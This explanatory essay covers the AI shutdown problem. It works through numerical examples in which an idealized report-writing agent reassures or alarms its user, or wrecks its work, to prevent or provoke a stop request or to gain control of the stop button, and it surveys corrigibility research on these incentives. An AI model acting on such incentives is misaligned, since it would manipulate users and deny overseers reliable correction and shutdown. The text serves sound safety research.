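# Why valuing stopping and finishing equally does not remove an AI agent's incentives over its stop button

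## The stop clause and the two ways it goes wrong

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to build an AI agent that stops when people ask it to, does not try to influence whether they ask, and otherwise does its job well. An AI agent here means a program that pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by reading files, running code and sending messages. People who give an agent a task usually want to be able to call it off, because the goal may turn out to be wrong or the work may start to do damage. So they add a stop clause to the instruction, such as "write the report, but stop if asked."

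The clause is easy to honour in a simple program, where a programmer adds a few lines of code that halt everything when a signal arrives. It becomes difficult once the agent understands its situation well enough to affect whether the signal arrives, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015). Such an agent might disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk people out of pressing it, or build other agents that have no button. The paper came from three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It introduced the word "corrigible" for a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it.

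A report-writing agent has mild versions of the same options, since it can send its user a reassuring progress note or an alarming one. Here a *stop request*, or button press, means the event after which the agent should stop. "The button" means any channel people can use to make that request, including a typed message.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, describes an agent whose goal covers only its task but whose code also contains a shutdown routine. If the agent can edit its own code and predict what the routine does, it has a reason to delete the routine, because a halted agent completes no tasks. The natural fix is to make stopping part of the goal. One part of the goal then applies when nobody presses the button, and another part, which rewards stopping, applies when somebody does. An agent with this two-part goal has a reason to keep the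 shutdown routine, and even to write one if it is missing. But it also has a new reason to care whether anyone presses the button.

### Three steps

Soares and his co-authors studied the two-part goal in a model with three steps. The agent acts, people press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did and acts again. In the report-writing case, the agent first drafts some pages and may attach a note to the user. The user reads any note and decides whether to ask the agent to stop. The agent then stops or finishes the report.

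One of two rules scores the outcome, depending on whether the stop button is pressed. If it isn't pressed, the rule is the programmers' first attempt at stating what they want, and the score the agent expects in that case is the *finishing value*, F. If it is pressed, the simplest version of the other rule gives a higher score if the agent shuts down and a lower score if it does anything else. The higher score is the *stopping value*, S. The *press probability*, p, is the probability the agent assigns to the button being pressed, given what the agent does at the first step.

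We can solve such a model backward from the last step. After a press, the agent shuts down because shutting down earns S and everything else earns less. This holds whether S is 4 or 16, as long as disobeying earns less than S. The level of S matters at the first step, when the agent chooses among actions that lead to different press probabilities.

### Expected utility

The agent picks that action by comparing *expected utilities*. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Carrying it has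 an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should carry it.

The encyclopedia then changes the values but keeps their order: 4 for carrying the umbrella, 8 for walking dry and unburdened, and 2 for getting wet. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The best choice under uncertainty depends on the distances between the values as well as their order. Similarly, the stop clause taken alone expresses the same preference for shutting down after a press for any S above the score for disobedience. But once S and F are part of the same sum, the value chosen for S determines how the agent behaves before the press.

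One reason to treat an AI system as a maximizer of this kind is that anyone who knows the function can compute which actions maximize it. Another is that, according to several theorems, an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it maximized expected utility. Words such as "values" and "prefers" can be read in that as-if sense, with no claim about an inner life.

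Real systems do not come with such a function for programmers to edit. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes this and compares the model to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope. It argues that anyone who cannot solve the exercise will do worse with a real hill. That is a fair defence of studying the model, but it leaves open how closely a given AI system resembles the model.

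The evidence that language models act on a utility function is mixed. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, and found that larger models' choices fit a utility function better. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% in the largest. But the researchers inferred that function from the models' answers; nobody wrote it or set a term in it such as "S = 10". A model also may not act on the ranking fitted to its answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that if their essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Blind judges preferred the text written for an outcome the model ranked high over one written for an outcome it ranked low 51.2% of the time, about what chance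 would give. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time. The experiment looked for an effect of preferences only in the quality of the writing, and it gave the models no way to influence a stop request. Still, the result is a reason to treat the calculations below as describing an idealized agent.

### What a good stop button requires

Soares and his co-authors listed five conditions that the combined scoring rule should meet:

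1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if people press the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents, including successors to itself, only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

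They knew of no rule that met all five. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still evaluates its own method against the list, and claims to meet every item except the one about new agents, for which it offers an extension. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and proves that no single reward function can satisfy the whole list across a broad class of decision problems in which the agent can both shut itself down and tamper with its own rewards.

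The bans on preventing and on causing a press are the two that are in tension. Together they rule out any *button-related incentive*, meaning any reason the agent has to change whether, when or in which circumstances the stop request comes, or whether the button works.

### The sum behind the dilemma

With probability p the request comes and the agent scores S. With probability 1 − p it does not come and the agent scores F. So

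expected value = (1 − p)F + pS.

Suppose some action raises p by an amount d and changes nothing else. Probability d moves from the case worth F to the case worth S, so the total changes by d(S − F). Raising p therefore loses value if S is below F and gains value if S is above F, and lowering p does the opposite. The change is zero for every d only when S equals F.

Interference usually lowers the value of finishing, since writing a note to the user takes time away from the report. If the action lowers that value by c, the agent subtracts c multiplied by the new probability that no stop request comes. The loss counts only in that case, because after a press the agent receives S whatever state the report is in.

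Now put in numbers. Finishing is worth 10, and an agent that just gets on with the work puts the probability of a stop request at 0.3. A note that reassures the user cuts this to 0.1. A note that alarms the user lifts it to 0.8. Writing either note takes some effort away from the report and lowers F to 9.5. Three different stopping values give these totals:

| Stopping value | No note | Reassuring note | Alarming note |
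|---|---|---|---|
| S = 4 | **8.2** | **8.95** | 5.1 |
| S = 10 | **10** | 9.55 | 9.9 |
| S = 16 | 11.8 | 10.15 | **14.7** |

At S = 4, working without a note gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Reassuring the user gives 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.95, so the agent writes a slightly worse report to make the user less likely to stop it. At S = 16, the agent does best by frightening the user, which gives 0.2 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 16 = 14.7, against 11.8 for simply working. At S = 10, either note would lower the agent's expected value, so it sends neither.

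### Two theorems

Soares and his co-authors proved that the problem at S = 4 and S = 16 is general. By their Theorem 1, for any action that is worse than the default under the normal goal but makes a press less likely, there is a threshold for S below which the agent prefers that action to the default.

The proof compares two expected values. The default is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × S. Reassuring the user is worth 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × S. To see where the difference comes from, split the possibilities into groups. In 70% of cases no request would have come anyway, and there the agent has thrown away half a point, a loss of 0.35 on average. In 10% of cases the request comes in spite of the note, and the agent gets S either way. In the remaining 20% the note averts a request, and the agent gets 9.5 where it would have got S. Reassuring therefore pays when

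0.2 × (9.5 − S) > 0.35,

that is, when S is below 7.75. At S = 4 the left side is 1.1, which exceeds 0.35 by the 0.75 that separates 8.95 from 8.2.

The argument does not depend on these particular figures. If the action loses the agent more points or is less effective, the threshold drops, sometimes a long way, but it never disappears. For example, an action that loses 5 points and shifts the press probability by only 0.01 becomes attractive when S is below −345. So the theorem shows that each trick has some stopping value low enough to make it worthwhile, not that an agent with a modestly low S will try every trick available to it. Tricks that are effective and lose few points need only a small shortfall.

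Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, an action that loses some points and makes a press more likely. The agent prefers such an action when S, the value of stopping, is above a threshold. In 50% of cases, the alarming note leads to a stop worth S instead of a finished report worth 10. In the 20% of cases where no stop request comes despite the note, it loses half a point. The agent prefers to write the note when 0.5 × (S − 10) is greater than 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the threshold is 10.2.

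The paper is careful not to define the action as dishonest. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a helper program obeys the stop button, and programmers who see this might feel less need to press it. That action fits the description in Theorem 1, and nobody would object to it. The theorems establish that the score rewards a change in p equally whether or not the agent uses deceit to bring it about.

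The result also holds under weaker assumptions than expected utility maximization. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considered an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He assumed, among other things, that the agent's preferences are not circular, that it prefers a higher chance of the better outcome, and that it has no aversion to button-tampering itself. Under those conditions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the unpressed outcome, and to cause it if it prefers the pressed outcome.

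Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog would rather eat what it found on the pavement, but it drops the food when told to. Likewise, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to carry on until it is asked to stop, and then prefer to comply. The request is also evidence that carrying on would turn out badly. The distinction is sound, and it weakens any argument that infers defiance of a direct order from a preference for finishing. It is a weaker reply to the case of the report writer, who acts before any order is given and sends the reassuring note to prevent one. Thorstad's own statement of the problem still includes the requirement that the agent not prevent requests to stop.

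### Why provoking the request can be worse

An agent that wants to be stopped is mostly harmless if it can press its own stop button. It presses the button and shuts down, and its owners have paid for a useless program. The danger arises when only people can press the button. They use it to halt a system that is behaving badly, so the agent can reliably get them to press it by behaving badly. Soares and his co-authors warned that such an agent "might end up executing intentionally harmful actions" for this purpose.

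The report writer with S = 16 shows how far this can go. Suppose it ruins the report completely, so that the finishing value falls to zero, and does so in a manner that makes a stop request 95% certain. Its expected value is 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, more than the 14.7 it gets from a merely alarming note. Worse conduct scores better, as long as it makes the press more certain. An agent with S = 4 faces a tighter limit. Even a trick that abolished all risk of a stop request would raise its total from 8.2 to at most 10, so it will never give up more than 1.8 points of finishing value for one. It is heading for the case in which the report counts, and so it has a reason to protect the report. The provoking agent is heading for the case in which the report counts for nothing. (If the normal goal is itself badly mistaken, of course, an agent that protects it and cannot be stopped may do the greater damage.)

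Thorstad drops the ban on causing requests, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe does well to encourage its own shutdown. This is hard to dispute when the agent's warnings are honest. But d(S − F) contains no term for whether people have good reason to stop the work, so at S = 16 the agent alarms the user whether the report is going wrong or going perfectly. A participant in the discussion under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* objects to interference in either direction on the ground that the button is there so that people can choose whether to press it.

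### Making the two values equal

One response is to leave S unchanged and penalize the agent for manipulation. With S = 4, a 1-point penalty for sending a reassuring note lowers the agent's total to 7.95, below the 8.2 for honest work, so the agent no longer sends the note. But it can still gain by lowering the press probability in ways the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and his co-authors wanted to remove the incentive itself. They objected that such a penalty leads the agent to look for these loopholes, and that a system searching for ways around its makers is already badly designed, even if they expect the search to fail.

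In their simplest model, setting S equal to the highest score the agent can reach if nobody presses the button removes the incentive to write either note. For the report writer, that score is 10. The term d(S − F) is then zero for every d, so writing a note would only lower the agent's score. The agent writes neither the reassuring note nor the alarming one, and it still stops when asked. This is *equal valuation*, or indifference, which means that the agent's average score is the same whether or not the request comes.

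With these figures, any S between 7.75 and 10.2 keeps the agent from writing either note, so the match need not be exact. That tolerance exists only because the agent loses half a point by writing a note. If it loses only 0.05, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.02. If it loses nothing, only an S of exactly 10 works, and even then the three options tie, so the agent is indifferent between interfering and not interfering. A more capable agent can presumably influence its user at a smaller loss, by adding one well-chosen sentence to a progress note it was going to send anyway, so it needs a closer match. And 10 is the right value for S only while the agent expects the report to be worth 10.

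## Setting the stopping value once: setbacks, windfalls and the worth of controlling the button

Suppose the designers work out the matching value before the agent starts, write it into the agent's goal and never change it. This is a *fixed equal value*. The rule for it is the one that Soares and colleagues used in their simplest model, equation (10) of their paper:

S = the highest F that any available plan can reach.

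For the report writer that is 10.

Under this rule no interference can raise the agent's total above S. Take any first action, with finishing value F and press probability p. The expected value from the previous section can be rearranged as

(1 − p)F + pS = S − (1 − p)(S − F).

S is the highest possible finishing value, so S − F is never negative, and every action is worth either S or S minus some shortfall. This is why, at S = 10, both notes scored less than simply working.

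### An exact tie

The shortfall (1 − p)(S − F) is zero if the agent follows the best plan, because then F equals S. It is also zero if p is 1. If an agent wrecks the report in a way that guarantees the user will stop it, its expected score is 10, the same as for writing the report perfectly. The damage doesn't reduce the expected score because it would matter only if the user didn't stop the agent.

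Provoking a stop ties with honest work only if the stop is certain. If wrecking the report makes a stop request 95% likely, the total is 9.5, and at 99.9% it is 9.99. An agent that depends on a person to press the button can presumably never be certain, so provocation comes close to honest work without equalling it. An agent that can press its own button can guarantee the stop, but it then stops without having done anything.

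Maximizing expected utility gives an agent no basis for choosing between options that tie. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) observed that if an agent is kept precisely indifferent, its choice will often be undefined. He considered letting a person break the tie but rejected the idea because stopping would always tie with the best alternative. The agent would have to ask whenever it could shut down, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

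A simpler remedy is to set S slightly too low. At S = 9.9, a guaranteed press is worth 9.9 and working is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9.9 = 9.97, so the agent works. The reassuring note is still worth less, at 9.54. Soares and his co-authors say in a footnote that a value near the one in equation (10) may be enough when manipulation would greatly reduce the agent's expected utility, but that S has to be closer to that value when the reduction is smaller.

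We can work out how much slack there is. Interference pays only if the gap between S and F is larger than

c × (probability of no press after interfering) ÷ (change in press probability),

where c is the finishing value that the agent loses by interfering. For the reassuring note this margin is 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 2.25, which gives the earlier threshold of 7.75. For the alarming note it is 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, which gives 10.2.

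The margin shrinks as c falls or as a press becomes more certain, and it reaches zero at p = 1 however much the agent loses. At S = 10.01, an agent that can guarantee a press gets 10.01 by doing so, even if it has to destroy the report, compared with 10.003 for working normally. What the agent loses by manipulating the button therefore gives some protection when S is slightly too low but none against a guaranteed press when S is slightly too high, so designers who have to guess S should err on the low side.

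Carey built a small game in which a trivial side effect determines the outcome. An AI system can take a safe action worth 1 to people, or a risky one that is equally likely to gain them 2 or lose them 50. In a tenth of cases, a sign error in the system's goal makes it count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. People can order a shutdown at one point on the risky path, and the system will obey an order it receives there, but it can also take a route that avoids that point.

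Carey first tried a large reward for shutting down, but then both the faulty system and the correct one shut down, and people got nothing from either. Next he set the reward equal to what the system would expect to receive once it had reached the shutdown point. If a detour around that point loses the system a trivial amount, the faulty version goes to the shutdown point and people can stop it, but if the detour gains it a trivial amount, it takes the detour. Carey thought a gain just as realistic as a loss, since a system might find another use for the button's hardware. When the detour brings a gain, no strategy gives people a positive expected result.

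### Setbacks and windfalls

So far the report has been certain to be worth 10. Suppose now that the agent needs figures from an old database and has a 0.8 chance of recovering them. The report is worth 10 with the figures and nothing without them. F is therefore 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the designers set S to 8.

Partway through, the agent discovers that much of the database is corrupt, and its chance of success drops to 0.3. F is now 3 and S is still 8. By the earlier formula d(S − F), raising the press probability by 0.5 is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If instead the database opens without trouble, F rises to 10. Stopping is then 2 points worse than finishing, and cutting the press probability from 0.3 to 0 is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

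| What the agent has learned | F | S | Total at p = 0.3 | Total if a press is certain | Total if a press is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The database is corrupt | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | **8** | 3 |
| The figures are safe | 10 | 8 | 9.4 | 8 | **10** |

Before the setback, wrecking the report in a way that guarantees a stop request was worth as much to the agent as working. Now wrecking it is worth 8 and carrying on is worth 4.5, so the agent clearly prefers to wreck it.

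A much smaller setback is enough to make the agent favour sending the alarming note. The margin for that note was 0.2, so the agent starts to favour sending it once F falls below 7.8, which happens when the chance of recovering the figures drops from 80% to just under 78%. Good news has a weaker effect in this example. The margin for the reassuring note was 2.25, and even complete success raises F to only 2 above the stopping value, so the agent still doesn't send it. The agent would then send a note that lost the same half point but removed all risk of a stop, because that would be worth 9.5, against 9.4 for sending nothing.

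The news can also come from the user. If a request to stop is evidence against carrying on, as Thorstad argues, a worried question is presumably weaker evidence of the same kind. An agent that treats the question as evidence lowers its estimate of F. Because S stays fixed at 8, the agent then has a reason to make the user more worried.

Windfalls matter more when there is no limit on what the agent can gain. Soares and his co-authors described an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It expects to do much more for its normal goal with the winnings, so it now has a reason to prevent its shutdown. If its prospects worsen instead, it may cause its own shutdown to avoid the loss.

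Suppose a report is certain to be worth 8 points, and the agent also holds a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1,000 points. F is 9, so the designers set S to 9. If the ticket wins, F rises to 1,008, and removing a 0.3 risk of being stopped is worth 299.7 points to the agent. If the ticket loses, F falls to 8, and the agent would now rather be stopped, even though it gave losing a probability of 99.9%. The designers could not have chosen a better number before the draw, because the possible changes in F cancel out on average, but S no longer equals F after either result.

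The companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses the same repair. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which action it ranks highest. An imagined computer scientist therefore proposes scaling the agent's two utility functions, one for normal work and one for shutdown, until the agent expects the same utility from each. According to the page, this "can work for a single moment, but not much longer", because the agent's options change over time. After every setback, the agent would want to press the shutdown button because shutdown would then give it the higher score.

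The computer scientist is right that designers can rescale, but rescaling only lets them choose a single number once, while F changes with each piece of news.

### What control of the button is worth

The agent has a reason to interfere even before any news arrives. Before it opens the database, S and F are both 8. If the user's decision to stop it is unrelated to how the recovery goes, the agent expects a value of 8 whatever the probability of a press.

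Now give the agent control of the button, and let it decide after it has learned whether the recovery worked. If it has the figures, it leaves the button alone and scores 10. If it doesn't, it presses the button and scores 8 instead of 0. Its expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6.

That is 1.6 more than before, so the agent would give up to 1.6 points for control of the button, even though S exactly equals F.

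To see where the 1.6 comes from, let a be the probability of a press if the recovery succeeds and b the probability of a press if it fails. A press after success loses 2 points, and success has a probability of 0.8, so these presses take away 1.6a on average. A press after failure gains 8 points, and failure has a probability of 0.2, so these presses add 1.6b. The total is

8 + 1.6(b − a).

If a and b are equal, it makes no difference whether both are 0.1 or 0.9. A fixed equal value therefore removes the agent's interest in how often people press the button when their presses don't depend on results. The agent still has an interest in the circumstances in which people press it.

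Decision analysts call this quantity the *value of control*. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2016) describes it as the most that a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. The paper distinguishes it from the *value of do*, the most one should pay to fix the variable at its single best setting.

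Their example is a firm that sees a forecast of demand before it decides how much stock to hold. Forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" is worth nothing, because the forecast then carries no information about real demand, but making it track demand accurately is worth something. The same is true of the stop button. Fixing it at "pressed" or "not pressed" gives 8 either way, so the value of do is zero, but making it depend on how the report turns out is worth 1.6.

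The agent also needs to know the result in time. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook section on decision networks at artint.info, illustrates this with someone who must decide whether to report a fire. The expected utility is −22.6 if nothing is changed. It rises to −2.0 if the person controls whether there is smoke and can see whether there is a fire. The gain comes from seeing the fire, because the person can then report one exactly when it is there. If the person controls the smoke but can't see the fire, the expected utility falls below the original to −23.2, because smoke no longer indicates whether there is a fire.

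Likewise, influence over the button adds no value for a report writer that must decide before it learns the result, and neither does learning the result if it cannot influence the button. Together they are worth 1.6. The agent can also use a clue instead of the full result. If it presses based on a clue that is correct 90% of the time, then b is 0.9, a is 0.1, and its expected value is 9.28.

This gives the agent reasons to do things that don't look like sabotage. Suppose the user plans to review the work at noon, and the database recovery finishes at two. The agent would gain by asking the user to postpone the review until three. If the recovery has failed by then, the agent can send a note that raises the press probability from 0.3 to 0.8. The delay is therefore worth 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 to the agent in advance, if it loses nothing by asking. The user might well agree to wait for the result.

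The agent gains little from controlling the button when the user usually stops failing reports and leaves successful ones alone, because the user is already pressing it much as the agent would. If b is 0.9 and a is 0.1 without interference, the agent expects 9.28, and full control would add only 0.32. But the agent's goal defines success and failure. If that goal rewards a long report and the user wants an accurate one, the user may stop the work when it is going well by the agent's measure and let it continue when it is going badly. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, the agent expects only 6.72, and control of the button is worth 2.88. Control is worth most to the agent when the user disagrees with it about what counts as good work, which is also when people most need the button.

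Uncertainty also makes control of the button more valuable. The database report has an F of 8, as do a report certain to be worth 8 and a gamble worth 80 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so the same S matches all three. An agent that controls the button and sees the result before deciding whether to stop expects 8 from the certain report, 9.6 from the database report and 15.2 from the gamble. Because it can stop and receive 8 whenever a project fails, such an agent does best by taking large risks.

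A high value of control doesn't mean that the agent will try to seize the button. *Agent Incentives* (2021) notes that a variable can have a positive value of control even if the agent has no way to affect it, so the paper defines a separate *instrumental control incentive*, which takes the agent's limitations into account. Control would be worth 1.6 to the report writer, but this affects its behaviour only if it can get control by giving up less than that.

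Designers might try to make sure no such means exists. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) warns that a model of what an agent can influence is often only an approximation. In one Super Mario game, for instance, the right sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code, which a designer's diagram of the game would probably leave out.

All of this happens because stopping and finishing are equal only on average, not in each outcome. The stopping value of 8 is the probability-weighted average of a report worth 10 and a report worth 0. To remove the gain from timing the press, S would have to be 10 if the recovery succeeds and 0 if it fails.

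### Why designers cannot know the number in advance

Even matching the two values at the outset takes knowledge that designers don't usually have. Equation (10) uses the best score over every available plan. That score is easy to find when the only plans are "write no note", "write a reassuring note" and "write an alarming note". In general, as Arbital notes, designers cannot foresee the best plans that an AI will be able to find, so they cannot scale the values to match. Soares and his co-authors also warned that the expected finishing value may be unknown while people are building the agent.

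People often give a task to a capable agent because they don't know the best way to do it. The designers of the report writer might choose S = 8 with the old database in mind. If the agent then thinks of asking another office for a clean copy of the figures, F is 10 from the start, and the agent has a reason to avoid being stopped. Or the designers might choose S = 10 because they imagine a plan worth 10 that the agent cannot carry out. If its best real plan is worth 9, making sure the button is pressed is worth more to the agent than doing the task honestly.

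Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, found a related difficulty with a constant bonus for obeying the user's shutdown instruction, set high enough to outweigh the task instead of equalling it. If a task's results can range from 0 to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but three such tasks require a bonus above 30. Because the number of tasks can be arbitrarily large, no finite bonus chosen beforehand covers every case. An infinite bonus does not help, because adding the value of good or bad work to infinity gives the same total, so the agent could no longer tell them apart.

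The value a trained agent acts on may also differ from the number in its training reward. For *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson trained agents in a simple grid where reaching a target earned 32 points. On the way, they had to cross a tile that usually sent a shutdown request, which they could refuse. One group earned 2 points for accepting and another earned 128. With both of the grid's shutdown tiles active, the agents accepted shutdown in about 6% of test runs at 2 points and 9% at 128.

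An agent that earns 128 for stopping would maximise its reward by accepting every request and, if none comes, stepping back onto the tile until one does. Instead the agents mostly refused and went to the target, possibly because Hudson first trained them on example routes in which they refused requests. The size of the reward did matter in Hudson's second grid, where agents collected fruit worth 1 point each and could earn 64 for accepting a change of goal. In the version with the most fruit, they accepted about 96% of these changes. The experiments show that an agent can end training with behaviour far from what its rewards would make optimal, but they don't test equal values for stopping and finishing, because neither included a reward chosen to match the finishing value.

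The agent knows its own plans better than the designers do, so they could ask it for the number. But if they set S to whatever the agent reports, the agent gains by reporting a high number, because that raises its score whenever people stop it. The designers would do better to read the estimate directly from the agent's planning process, if they can find it there. S would then be right for the agent's actual plans until the agent learned something new about its prospects.

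## An agent that collects facts: why one equality cannot cover every outcome

In the database example, S stopped matching F because the agent learned something new. Even without new information, a fixed match is limited because most work can turn out well or badly, and a stopping value can equal only one finishing value at a time. Thornley made this precise with an agent whose job is to discover facts.

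The agent's run is short if people press the button early and shut it down, and long if they leave the button alone. A run of either length can yield from 0 to 5 facts. Between runs of the same length, the agent prefers the one with more facts. It needs this preference to be useful, because nobody could rely on an agent that was indifferent between finding 2 facts and finding 5.

Pairing each of the six short runs with each of the six long ones gives 36 pairs. An agent with no stake in the button would have no preference between the two runs in any pair. Thornley showed that the fact-collecting agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the pairs.

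### Why at most six pairs can tie

Suppose the designers have made the agent indifferent between stopping with 3 facts and continuing and finishing with 3. What happens if continuing would instead let it finish with 4?

1. The agent prefers continuing to 4 over continuing to 3, because it wants more facts.
2. It ranks continuing to 3 level with stopping with 3.
3. Suppose it did not prefer continuing to 4 over stopping with 3. It would then rank stopping with 3 at least as high as continuing to 4.
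4. By step 2, continuing to 3 would also rank at least as high as continuing to 4. That contradicts step 1.
5. So the agent prefers continuing to 4 over stopping with 3.

The same reasoning applies when the long run yields fewer facts, or when the short run's total changes. The agent prefers stopping with 3 facts to continuing and ending with 2, and stopping with 4 to continuing and ending with 3. If the agent values two outcomes equally, any improvement to one, however small, makes the agent prefer it.

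It follows that each short run can tie with only one long run. If stopping with 3 tied with both continuing to 3 and continuing to 4, those two long runs would tie with each other, and the agent would no longer care about the fourth fact. Six short runs with one tie each make 6 ties, and the agent has a preference in the remaining 30 pairs. If the ties fall where the numbers of facts are equal, the agent prefers the following:

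| | Continue to 0 | Continue to 1 | Continue to 2 | Continue to 3 | Continue to 4 | Continue to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop with 0** | tie | continue | continue | continue | continue | continue |
| **Stop with 1** | stop | tie | continue | continue | continue | continue |
| **Stop with 2** | stop | stop | tie | continue | continue | continue |
| **Stop with 3** | stop | stop | stop | tie | continue | continue |
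| **Stop with 4** | stop | stop | stop | stop | tie | continue |
| **Stop with 5** | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | tie |

Designers can change which pairs of outcomes tie, but they cannot get more than six ties. If they make stopping worth two extra facts, being stopped with 0 facts is worth the same as continuing and ending with 2, being stopped with 1 is worth the same as continuing and ending with 3, and so on. That leaves only 4 ties, and the agent would rather be stopped in 26 of the other 32 pairs. A bonus of half a fact produces no ties.

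The report writer had a single stopping value, whatever state the report was in. If the fact collector also has a single stopping value, equal to 3 facts, every short run ties with a long run that yields 3 facts, which again makes 6 ties. The agent would rather continue in the 12 pairs where the long run yields 4 or 5 facts, and be stopped in the 18 pairs where it yields fewer than 3.

The proportion of ties falls as the agent makes finer distinctions. If the agent can collect from 0 to 100 facts, there are 10,201 pairs and at most 101 ties, or about 1%. Thornley describes this as a trade-off, because an agent that distinguishes more finely between outcomes will more often have a preference about the button.

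He also calls the example "unduly precise", since a useful agent need only generally prefer more facts. The count also weights all 36 pairs equally, although an agent may meet some of them often and others never. If every long run yielded exactly 3 facts, one well-placed tie would be enough. But an agent whose work always yields the same amount gains nothing by working well, so equality is easy only when the agent is not much use. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls exact equality a "knife edge" that designers will rarely achieve.

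### What the argument assumes

The agent must have a *complete ranking*, which means that given any two outcomes, it ranks one above the other or ranks them exactly level. Thornley illustrates being exactly level with two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. You don't mind which you get, but if someone adds a dollar to one, you want that one. Completeness rules out the other kind of lack of preference, where the agent finds two outcomes too different to rank and still has no preference after one gets slightly better. Step 3 depends on this assumption, because it treats "does not prefer A to B" as "ranks B at least as high as A".

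The second assumption, *transitivity*, is that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Step 4 uses it to compare continuing to 3 with continuing to 4 by way of stopping with 3.

The third assumption is that the agent's preferences do not depend on which other options are available. If it ranks stopping with 3 facts and continuing to 3 facts equally when those are its only options, it still ranks them equally when it could also continue to 4. Without this assumption, the steps could not be combined, since each might hold only for its own set of options.

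Decision theorists dispute some of these principles as rules for rational choice. Thorstad mentions objections to transitivity and menu-independence but does not pursue them, although he criticises other parts of Thornley's case.

The argument uses no probabilities or numerical values, so it applies to more than just expected utility maximizers. For a maximizer with a fixed utility function, all three assumptions hold automatically and the proof takes one line. If stopping with 3 has the same utility as continuing to 3 and the same utility as continuing to 4, then continuing to 3 and continuing to 4 have the same utility. The result is nearly trivial in this form, but it matters because the same arithmetic applies to every S that designers might choose, so a better estimate of F cannot avoid the problem.

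### From a preference to an attempt

The agent's preference about the button matters because, by Thornley's First Theorem (described in the opening section), the agent acts on it. If the fact collector expects to stop with 3 facts if the button is pressed and to reach 4 if it isn't, it tries to prevent the press. If it expects a long run to yield only 2 facts, it tries to cause the press.

The theorem also requires menu-independence and an agent that thinks at least one step ahead. Thornley doubts that an agent that doesn't would be of much use. The theorem assumes that interfering with the button changes only the probability that it is pressed, so interfering has no other drawback. There is therefore no threshold like the one Soares and his co-authors found, and the agent will always act on even the slightest preference.

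Benavoli and colleagues proved Thornley's results again for an agent that learns a person's preferences. They assumed that the person's preferences about shutdown are independent of those about the task, so the agent adds one value for the task to another for shutting down or staying on. Suppose that continuing would yield 5 more facts. The agent will obey an instruction to stop only if it values shutting down at more than 5 facts, but then it will also shut down when told to carry on. Benavoli and colleagues propose making the value of shutting down depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is good if the person asked for it and bad otherwise.

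That determines what the agent should do once it has its instruction, but not which instruction it would prefer. An agent that always obeys can still compare "they asked, and I stopped with 3" with "they didn't ask, and I continued to 4", and the count of 36 pairs applies to those comparisons.

### Spending within a branch, but not on which branch occurs

The alignment researcher John Wentworth reached a similar conclusion in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* by starting from the behaviour people want. They want an agent that will spend resources to improve the outcome both if the button is pressed and if it isn't, but won't spend any to influence whether it is pressed.

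Applied to the fact collector, this means that the agent should respond to three offers as follows:

- It pays a small price to turn a long run with 3 facts into a long run with 4.
- It refuses to pay that price to swap a long run with 3 facts for a short run with 3, or the reverse.
- It refuses to pay that price to swap a long run with 4 facts for a short run with 3, or the reverse.

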